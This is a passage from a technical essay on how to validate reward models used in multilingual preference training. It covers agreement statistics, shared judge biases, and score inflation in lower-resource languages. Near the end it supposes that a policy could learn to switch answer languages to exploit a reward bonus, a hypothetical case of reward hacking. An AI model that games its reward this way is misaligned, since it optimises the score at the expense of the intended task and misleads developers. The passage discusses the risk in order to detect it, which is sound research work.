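Suppose the labels are "first answer" and "second answer", in random order. Each rater then picks the first answer about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 87.3% agreement gives a kappa of 0.75. Now suppose the labels are "Command R+" and "Command", and both raters prefer Command R+ in 91% of pairs. Chance agreement rises to

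$$0.91^2 + 0.09^2 = 0.836, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.873-0.836}{1-0.836} = 0.22$$

Both calculations use the same verdicts, but labelling them by position compares the raters with coin tosses, while labelling them by generator compares the raters with two people who know only that Command R+ usually wins. In the second calculation, each rater would prefer Command's answer in about 46 of 512 pairs, and both would prefer it in only about 14. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would prefer it in about 4. The raters would therefore agree on only a little more than which generator usually wins.

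The 91% figure is how often the reward model ranked the translated answer lower in the training data. Dang and colleagues do not report the split in the validation sample, so the kappa of 0.22 is an illustration, not an estimate. If both raters preferred Command R+ in 80% of pairs, kappa would be 0.60. Agreement was about the same in English, where Command's answers needed no translation, as in other languages. A shared bias against translated text is therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement, though a shared preference for Command R+ still could.

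Fixed answer positions can cause the same problem. RewardBench stores the correct answer first in every pair. If a judge sees the pairs in that order, its kappa is zero however accurate it is, because the answer key, which is treated as the second rater, has the same label for every pair. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions and measured kappas from 0.616 to 0.898.

Some researchers avoid kappa when one verdict dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With the 91% split, 87.3% agreement gives 0.75 on PABAK and 0.85 on AC1. These measures are suitable when the only question is whether two raters give the same answers. They are less useful for validating a labeller, because two raters that always rejected the translated answer would get a perfect score on both, and a developer could apply that rule without a reward model.

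Two judges can have similar agreement rates but different kappas if they differ even modestly in how often they use each verdict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 75.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini.

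### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement does place a limit on how far apart two raters' accuracies can be. Suppose people have marked one answer in each pair as better. If one rater is right about a pair and the other is wrong, they must disagree. Write $a_R$ and $a_J$ for the accuracy of the reward model and the judge, $d$ for the share of pairs on which they disagree, and $h$ for the share of those disagreements on which people side with the reward model. Then

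$$a_R - a_J = d\,h - d\,(1-h) = d\,(2h-1)$$

Since $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the accuracies differ by at most $d$, which is 12.7 points here. If GPT-4 Turbo is right on 80% of pairs, the reward model is right on between 67% and 93%. The 80% assumption is reasonable for English, where the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested matched between 79% and 85% of human verdicts on MT-Bench, excluding human ties. In a language where the judge is right on only 60% of pairs, the same agreement would mean the reward model's accuracy is between 47% and 73%.

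The pairs on which both raters agree will also include errors. If the judge is 80% accurate, both raters are wrong on 7.3% of all pairs when the reward model is right in every disagreement, and on 20% when it is wrong in every disagreement. Between about a twelfth and a quarter of their shared verdicts would therefore be mistakes.

The same limit means that a reward model much more accurate than the judge cannot agree with it very often. On a set of creative-writing preferences, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports an accuracy of 81.8% in English for the best reward model, which reasons before it gives a verdict, and 68.7% for the best prompted judge. The two can agree on at most 86.9% of pairs. A developer who required the 87.3% agreement that Dang and colleagues measured would therefore have to reject the reward model, even though it is more accurate than the judge. Reward models also averaged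 higher accuracy than judges, 58.2% compared with 53.9%, though neither average is far above chance.

### Agreement and independence

Dang and colleagues used a separate reward model to keep the judge's biases out of the training data, then cited the model's agreement with the judge as evidence of its quality. These aims conflict, because a reward model that agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on every pair would produce the same training data as GPT-4 Turbo, biases included, even if a different company had built it.

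The invented example from the previous section, in which a score is the answer's quality plus the rater's private taste, can put numbers on this. Let quality have a variance of 1, let each rater's taste have a variance of $v$, and let $c$ be the correlation between the two tastes. If scores follow a bell curve, the raters' scores have a correlation $r$ and they agree on this share of pairs:

$$r = \frac{1+cv}{1+v}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

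We get each rater's accuracy by replacing $r$ with $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, the correlation between the rater's score and quality. The last column of the table shows how much of the gain measured by the judge comes from the judge's own preferences.

| Variance of taste | Correlation between tastes | Agreement | Accuracy of each rater | Judge's taste in the measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 73% | 80% | 0 |
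| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81% | 80% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 87% | 80% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.23 |
| 0.085 | 0 | 87% | 91% | 0 |

Two very different situations can produce 87% agreement. In the first, the reward model and the judge are each right 91% of the time and their biases are small and unrelated, so using a separate reward model works as intended. In the second, each is right only 80% of the time and they share most of their biases, so the separate reward model removes less than a quarter of the bias. The agreement rate can't be used to distinguish these situations, although a very low rate would still have been a useful warning. At 50%, the reward model's rankings would have been unrelated to the judge's, and at least one of the two would have been a poor rater.

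### Both raters against human labels

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, scored reward models and judges against the same human preferences. They used 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with answers by 20 models. The prompts were in over 121 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. They left out pairs that people had called ties. In a separate test, the reward models and judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question.

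| Rater | Agrees with people | Agrees when people chose the shorter answer | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 67.3% | 52.3% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 66.5% | 50.1% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B (reward model) | 64.6% | 54.0% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (reward model) | 62.1% | 45.8% | 60% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (reward model) | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% |
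| Baseline that rewards length | 59.8% | 6.1% | 46% |

The best reward model was about as accurate as the judges on both tests, but models with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts. Given their accuracy scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Athene-RM-70B could agree on as few as 34% of these pairs or as many as 99%, depending on how many mistakes they shared.

The column for shorter answers suggests that reward models and judges make some of the same mistakes. For most raters of both kinds, agreement with people fell to near chance when people had preferred the shorter answer. Some drop is expected, because extra detail often makes an answer better and this group also includes careless votes for worse answers. But if a reward model and a judge both favor longer answers, they will agree on many of these pairs and both be wrong. One exception was Nemotron, which agreed with people less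 often overall but more often than any other rater when they chose the shorter answer.

For translated answers, the more worrying shared error is in judging naturalness. Mikhailov and colleagues found that on naturalness, their five best judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.47 but with people at only 0.24. On 11.2% of the pairs, all five gave the same verdict on naturalness and the human annotator gave a different one. They tested no reward models and had only one annotator per pair, so the result doesn't apply directly here. But it makes agreement about fluent wording weak evidence that readers would share the preference.

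### A better validation

The cheapest improvement is to have people label only the disagreements. A sample of 512 pairs with 87.3% agreement has about 65. By the formula above, the difference in accuracy depends only on these pairs, so labeling them measures it as precisely as labeling all 512 would, to within about 3 points. With one such sample per language, 23 languages would need around 1,500 labels instead of nearly 12,000.

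Labels on the disagreements show which rater is better, but not whether either is good. For that, people also need to label a random sample of the pairs on which the raters agree. Suppose they side with the reward model on 39 of the 65 disagreements, and reject the shared verdict on 15 of 100 agreed pairs. The reward model's accuracy is then

$$0.873 \times 0.85 + 0.127 \times 0.6 = 0.82$$

and the judge's is 0.79. The 15 rejected verdicts are the most valuable part of the exercise, because no comparison between the two models could have found them. If most of them favour the longer or the more fluent answer, the developer has learned which bias the models share.

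Disagreements are often close calls, so a single annotator may add a lot of noise. Random labelling errors pull $h$ toward one half and make the two raters look more alike than they are. Using several annotators per pair would reduce this problem. Annotators should also be able to mark ties, since a pair of responses that people can't choose between is no evidence against either model.

The choice of answers matters as much as the labels. Dang and colleagues' validation sample contains only answers from Cohere models, so it cannot show whether the reward model favours Cohere. A better sample would include three kinds of pair:

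- a Cohere answer against one from an unrelated company, to see whether the reward model favours its own family more than people do
- an OpenAI answer against one from an unrelated company, as the same test for GPT-4 Turbo
- two answers from companies related to neither rater, to measure how well both judge when family ties cannot affect the verdict

The sample should also resemble the rankings used in training. The preference data used prompts from ShareGPT rather than Dolly, and in RLOO the reward model compared two answers by Aya 23, which is harder than telling a direct answer from a translated one. Agreement can fall sharply when the task changes. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B matched 84.1% of the labels on MT-Bench but only 66.4% on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objectively correct answers. They recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of each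 kind, and running it in both answer orders. A developer could validate the judge in this comparison the same way.

Reporting results separately for each language and generator would show failures that an average hides, and some evidence suggests that the weakest results matter most. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to rank answers by Llama 3.1 8B, trained a separate policy on each set of rankings with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. A reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences predicted its policy's success better than the other measures did. Accuracy on the prompt categories where the reward model was weaker was a better predictor than its average accuracy. The correlation of about 0.8 is very uncertain because the study used only nine reward models, and the categories were types of prompt, not languages.

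Pairwise tests within a language can't detect a rater that gives every answer in that language a few extra points, because the extra points don't change how it ranks each pair. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares average scores across languages for both judges and reward models, and finds that scores for rejected answers vary with the language. This does no harm in DPO or RLOO, which only compare answers to the same prompt. But if a developer used one minimum score to filter data in all 23 languages, the filter would keep more bad answers in some languages than in others.

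## Errors that reward models bring of their own

A reward model from a different company than the judge can still be related to it, because developers usually build reward models from existing language models. The base model's biases may persist through preference training and affect the policy through the rankings.

### What a reward model keeps from its base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study using this method had found that a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same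 preference data.

The researchers measured the difference more broadly with a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

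The same difference exists in Llama and Gemma before any reward training. In DPO, a policy's shift in log-probability serves as its reward, and Christian and colleagues applied this idea to two finished models, as if training had turned Gemma into Llama. A plain log ratio would give huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the score is

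$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, the score is 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. Among 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

Preference training reduces the difference slowly. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it further took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both after that many. Two published reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

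One-word answers are very different from the answers in a preference dataset. When one answer is correct and the other is wrong, a preference for "freedom" will rarely decide the ranking, though the study doesn't measure how often it does. The study shows that a base model can have a lasting effect on a reward model, which makes one explanation for the CroCo results more plausible. In CroCo, the reward model was built on Qwen3, and a Qwen judge measured larger gains than a Mistral judge did.

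Preference data can also give reward models and judges similar biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that both kinds of model strongly favoured structured answers (89.5%) and more weakly favoured wordy ones (60.1%). The paper looked for the cause in the training data of widely used reward models. A developer who wants an independent reward model should therefore check its preference data as well as its base model.

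### Matching the reward model to the policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it works to choose the reward model with the best benchmark score. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories, including factuality, maths and safety. In five categories, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

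Reward models can match large judges on this test. The Qwen-based reward model from CroCo scored 78.4 and the one from *Tower+* scored 76.5. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5.

Reward models inherit skills as well as preferences from their base models. Qwen models are strong at maths, and among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, ones built on Qwen2.5-7B did better at maths than ones built on Llama models ten times as large.

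A reward model's benchmark score predicted its performance well when it only had to choose among finished answers. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

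Benchmark scores predicted results much less well in online training. The researchers trained the same Tülu model with 17 reward models, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which, as in RLOO, a reward model scores the policy's new answers. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models from the same lineage as the starting model, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised it to about the level of a DPO-trained version, which averaged 60.3. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse, even though some had higher benchmark scores. Results were also worse when a reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run.

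The mismatched models, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model. The researchers tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so the experiment didn't cover pairings such as a Qwen-based reward model with a Mistral policy. It also didn't show why the mismatch hurts.

This advice is compatible with the case for separation, because a reward model should be close to the policy for online training and unrelated to the judge for evaluation. Dang and colleagues met both conditions at the company level, with a Cohere reward model, a Cohere policy and an OpenAI judge. The two conditions conflict only when the judge and the policy are related, in which case the easiest solution is to change the judge. A close match between the reward model and the policy may matter less for DPO, because the reward model ranks finished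 answers, as in the test with 16 answers. But Malik and colleagues did not train policies on such rankings.

### Accuracy by language

A reward model trained mostly on English preferences may rank answers badly in other languages. To measure this in *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed poorly translated items. They tested 25 models, some as judges and some as reward models. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for the judges and by more than 8% for the reward models. The table shows three of the better performers in seven of the languages.

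| Language | GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | URM-Llama 3.1 8B (reward model) | BTRM-Qwen2 7B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.5% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
| Portuguese | 83.9% | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| Vietnamese | 84.3% | 79.7% | 73.2% |
| Turkish | 82.9% | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Hindi | 83.2% | 72.9% | 60.9% |
| Greek | 82.7% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Hebrew | 82.4% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Average of all languages | 83.5% | 76.2% | 70.5% |

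The reward model URM was least accurate in Hebrew, where another reward model, BTRM, was about as accurate as usual. BTRM was least accurate in Greek and Hindi. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will be accurate in a language because another one is.

Size explains only part of the judges' advantage. Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, had almost the same average accuracy as URM, a reward model of similar size, but it varied less across languages. Its accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 77.8%, while URM's ranged from 64.0% to 79.8%. URM's accuracy dropped most on ordinary chat, where it was 20.8 points lower than in English. On reasoning questions, which include maths and code, it was 6.6 points lower.

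Across all the models tested, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more text available for training.

Accuracy also fell by 1% to 3% when Gureja and colleagues replaced Google's translations with those of NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model. Dang and colleagues had used NLLB 3.3B to translate their prompts and Command's answers, so some of their reward model's errors may have come from poor translation.

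Most of their DPO data came from choosing between a translated answer and one written directly, a choice *M-RewardBench* doesn't test. Both answers in its pairs are usually translations, so the results can't show whether a reward model marks down the translated one too much when the other was written directly. A separate set of human-rated pairs tests how well models rank translations. On these, URM was right 79.8% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 82.2%, a much smaller gap than on the main benchmark, but the set covers only translation between English and either German or Chinese.

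The translated labels are also imperfect. Native speakers initially agreed with them on 84.1% of sampled pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers refined the data, but these higher figures are not an independent check because the researchers had discussed disagreements with the annotators and corrected some labels.

The Chatbot Arena comparisons that Frick and colleagues collected in 2024 involve no translation, because users wrote their own prompts and voted on the answers they received. But few languages have enough votes for a precise test. The margins below assume a reward model that agrees with people 65% of the time.

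| Language | Pairs | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8,842 | ±1.0 |
| Chinese | 1,823 | ±2.2 |
| Russian | 1,779 | ±2.2 |
| German | 568 | ±3.9 |
| Korean | 338 | ±5.1 |
| Japanese | 321 | ±5.2 |

The other hundred-plus languages share 2,367 pairs, or about 20 each. With 20 pairs, the margin of error is about 21 points, too wide to distinguish a good reward model from random guessing.

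### The same answer scored in 23 languages

Pairwise accuracy can't show whether a score means the same thing in every language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tests this with English items from RewardBench and their translations from *M-RewardBench*. In every language, four judges, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, scored 100 answers of each of four types on a scale of 1 to 5. Four reward models scored the same answers, and the researchers put those scores on a common scale. Averages for some of the languages follow.

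| Language | Judges, 1 to 5 | Reward models, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | +0.21 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |

Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was −0.81. Indonesian was an exception, receiving low scores despite having fairly little web text. The pattern also appeared in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, though neither is among the strongest models of 2026.

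The models agreed more on which languages scored highest and lowest than on the exact scores. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B had similar patterns across languages (a correlation of 0.59), while models from different families were often much less similar. The two could have inherited this similarity from their base model, but one pair is little evidence.

To see the practical effect, the researchers took the median score for each model and type of answer and used it as the threshold for every language. The share of answers above the threshold differed between the most and least favoured languages by 20.1 percentage points on reasoning, 33.8 on chat, 36.9 on safety and 43.0 on a set of difficult chat prompts. With Skywork, a Llama-based reward model, 23% of the English safety answers scored above the threshold, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

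One of these safety prompts is a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, Skywork correctly scored the answer that challenged the premise higher than the one that accepted it. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter that used the same threshold for both languages removed the English version and kept the Ukrainian one.

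Averaged over chat and safety, only one of the four reward models exceeded 90% pairwise accuracy, and URM was right on 56% of chat pairs in Hebrew. The paper therefore overstates its results when it describes accuracy as uniformly high, above 90%. The claim holds better for particular cases, but even where accuracy was above 95%, the share of accepted answers differed by up to 34 points between languages.

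The scores also cover only the rejected answer in each pair, which leaves two possible explanations. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer +4 and a bad one −4 in English. If it adds 2 points to everything in Hindi, the scores become +6 and −2. If it has trouble telling good from bad in Hindi and halves every score, they become +2 and −2. The bad answer's score rises by 2 points in both cases, but in the second the good answer's score falls and the gap shrinks from 8 to 4.

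Some of the evidence fits the second explanation. Scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. The reward models were also generally less accurate outside English. Both effects may be present, and scores for the better answers would show how much each contributes.

The translations are another possible cause. The paper describes them as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and had people check the results. If machine translation smoothed over the faults in some bad answers, those answers may have deserved slightly higher scores.

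### Uncertainty as a partial explanation

The researchers suggest that a model scores text more generously when it is more uncertain about it. They measure this uncertainty by adding up the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. The three tokens from the earlier perplexity example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, give 0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 = 4.16. Unlike perplexity, this measure isn't averaged over the tokens, so it grows with their number.

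Across the 23 languages, average uncertainty and average reward had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was weaker for each reward model alone, between 0.35 and 0.67. For the Gemma-based model on reasoning questions, it was −0.66.

The published numbers also probably contain a calculation error. For the Llama model behind URM, the measure averages 33.5 per token in English and 34.0 in Hebrew, but a model that gave each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would average 11.8. The two averages are nearly equal, so the totals differ mainly because the same content takes about 107 tokens in English and 278 in Hebrew. For this model, the measure may reflect how finely the text is split more than it reflects uncertainty.

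Other measures independently support the uncertainty explanation. URM predicts five qualities of an answer, and languages where these predictions disagreed more received higher scores (correlation of 0.73). The researchers also sampled five verdicts on each answer from each of two judges, and languages with more varied verdicts received higher scores (correlations of 0.68 and 0.65).

Even so, uncertainty doesn't explain the scores fully. An answer's language still helped predict its score in 15 of 16 tests after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Within a single language, answers with higher totals got higher scores on reasoning questions but often lower scores on chat. If uncertainty alone raised scores, it should have raised them on both.

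### When the extra points cancel

Whether these differences harm a policy depends on how the developer uses the scores. Write $q$ for the score that an answer would get in English, and suppose that the reward model stretches or shrinks this by a factor $a$ in another language and then adds a constant $b$:

$$r = a\,q + b$$

When two answers to a prompt are in the same language, the difference between their scores is

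$$(a\,q_1 + b) - (a\,q_2 + b) = a\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

The constant disappears. As long as $a$ is positive, the better-scoring answer stays the same, so a DPO dataset doesn't change. CroCo's rule also still picks the same rejected answer, because the average and the standard deviation change along with the scores.

In RLOO, the advantage of answer $i$ among $k$ answers becomes

$$A_i = a\,q_i + b - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(a\,q_j + b) = a\Big(q_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} q_j\Big)$$

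The constant cancels here too, so adding 3 points to every score leaves the advantages of the four answers in the first section at 0.67, 0.13, −0.40 and −0.40. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 would shrink the advantages to 0.53, 0.11, −0.32 and −0.32, so the policy would learn more slowly in that language.

These formulas assume that the reward model treats every answer in a language alike. If it misreads an idiom in only one of two Hindi answers, the error does not cancel when they are compared and can reverse their ranking. *M-RewardBench* measures such errors, so pairwise accuracy is still the right test for a model that only ranks answers within one language.

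### When they do not

A constant added to every score in one language matters when a developer filters all languages by one threshold. If a reward model gives Hindi answers 2 extra points and the filter keeps scores of 5 or more, the filter will keep Hindi answers that would score only 3 in English, even if the model ranks pairs of Hindi answers perfectly.

The researchers subtracted from each score its language's average deviation from the overall mean, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each language. This reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 points to 11.6. It also removed all differences between the language averages, but the subtraction would do that whatever their cause, so this does not confirm that a constant explains them, although the paper treats it as confirmation. The smaller acceptance gap is better evidence. Part of the remaining gap may be chance,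 since each rate comes from at most 100 answers.

Separate thresholds also require the developer to know each answer's language. In one test, the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a common language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. Because English answers score lower, the English threshold is also lower, and it let through 75% of the mislabelled cases instead of the intended 50%.

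Pooling scores across languages causes similar problems. If a developer keeps the top tenth of all answers, languages with inflated scores will be overrepresented. If the developer compares average rewards to decide which language needs more training, a neglected language may appear to be doing well.

In online training, pooling rewards across prompts mostly adds noise. Suppose two English answers score 1 and 3, and two equally good Hindi answers score 3 and 5 because of a 2-point bonus. The overall average is 3, so the English answers have advantages of −2 and 0, and the Hindi answers have advantages of 0 and +2. Training then strongly reinforces the better Hindi answer but not the equally good English one. Over many samples, this distortion averages out, because adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the expected update. With few samples, it can make training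 less stable. RLOO avoids the problem by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

RLOO has no such protection if the policy answers one prompt in two languages, because the difference in score then includes the difference between the two constants. With a 2-point bonus for Hindi, a Hindi answer would beat an English one that is 1 point better. The policy could therefore learn to switch languages for a higher reward. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* raises this risk but does not test it, since the study scored answers only in the language of the prompt. A reward model may penalise the wrong language by more than the bonus, which would remove the incentive to switch. A developer can check for this penalty before training by having the reward model score the same answer in the right language, in a wrong one and in a mixture of both.
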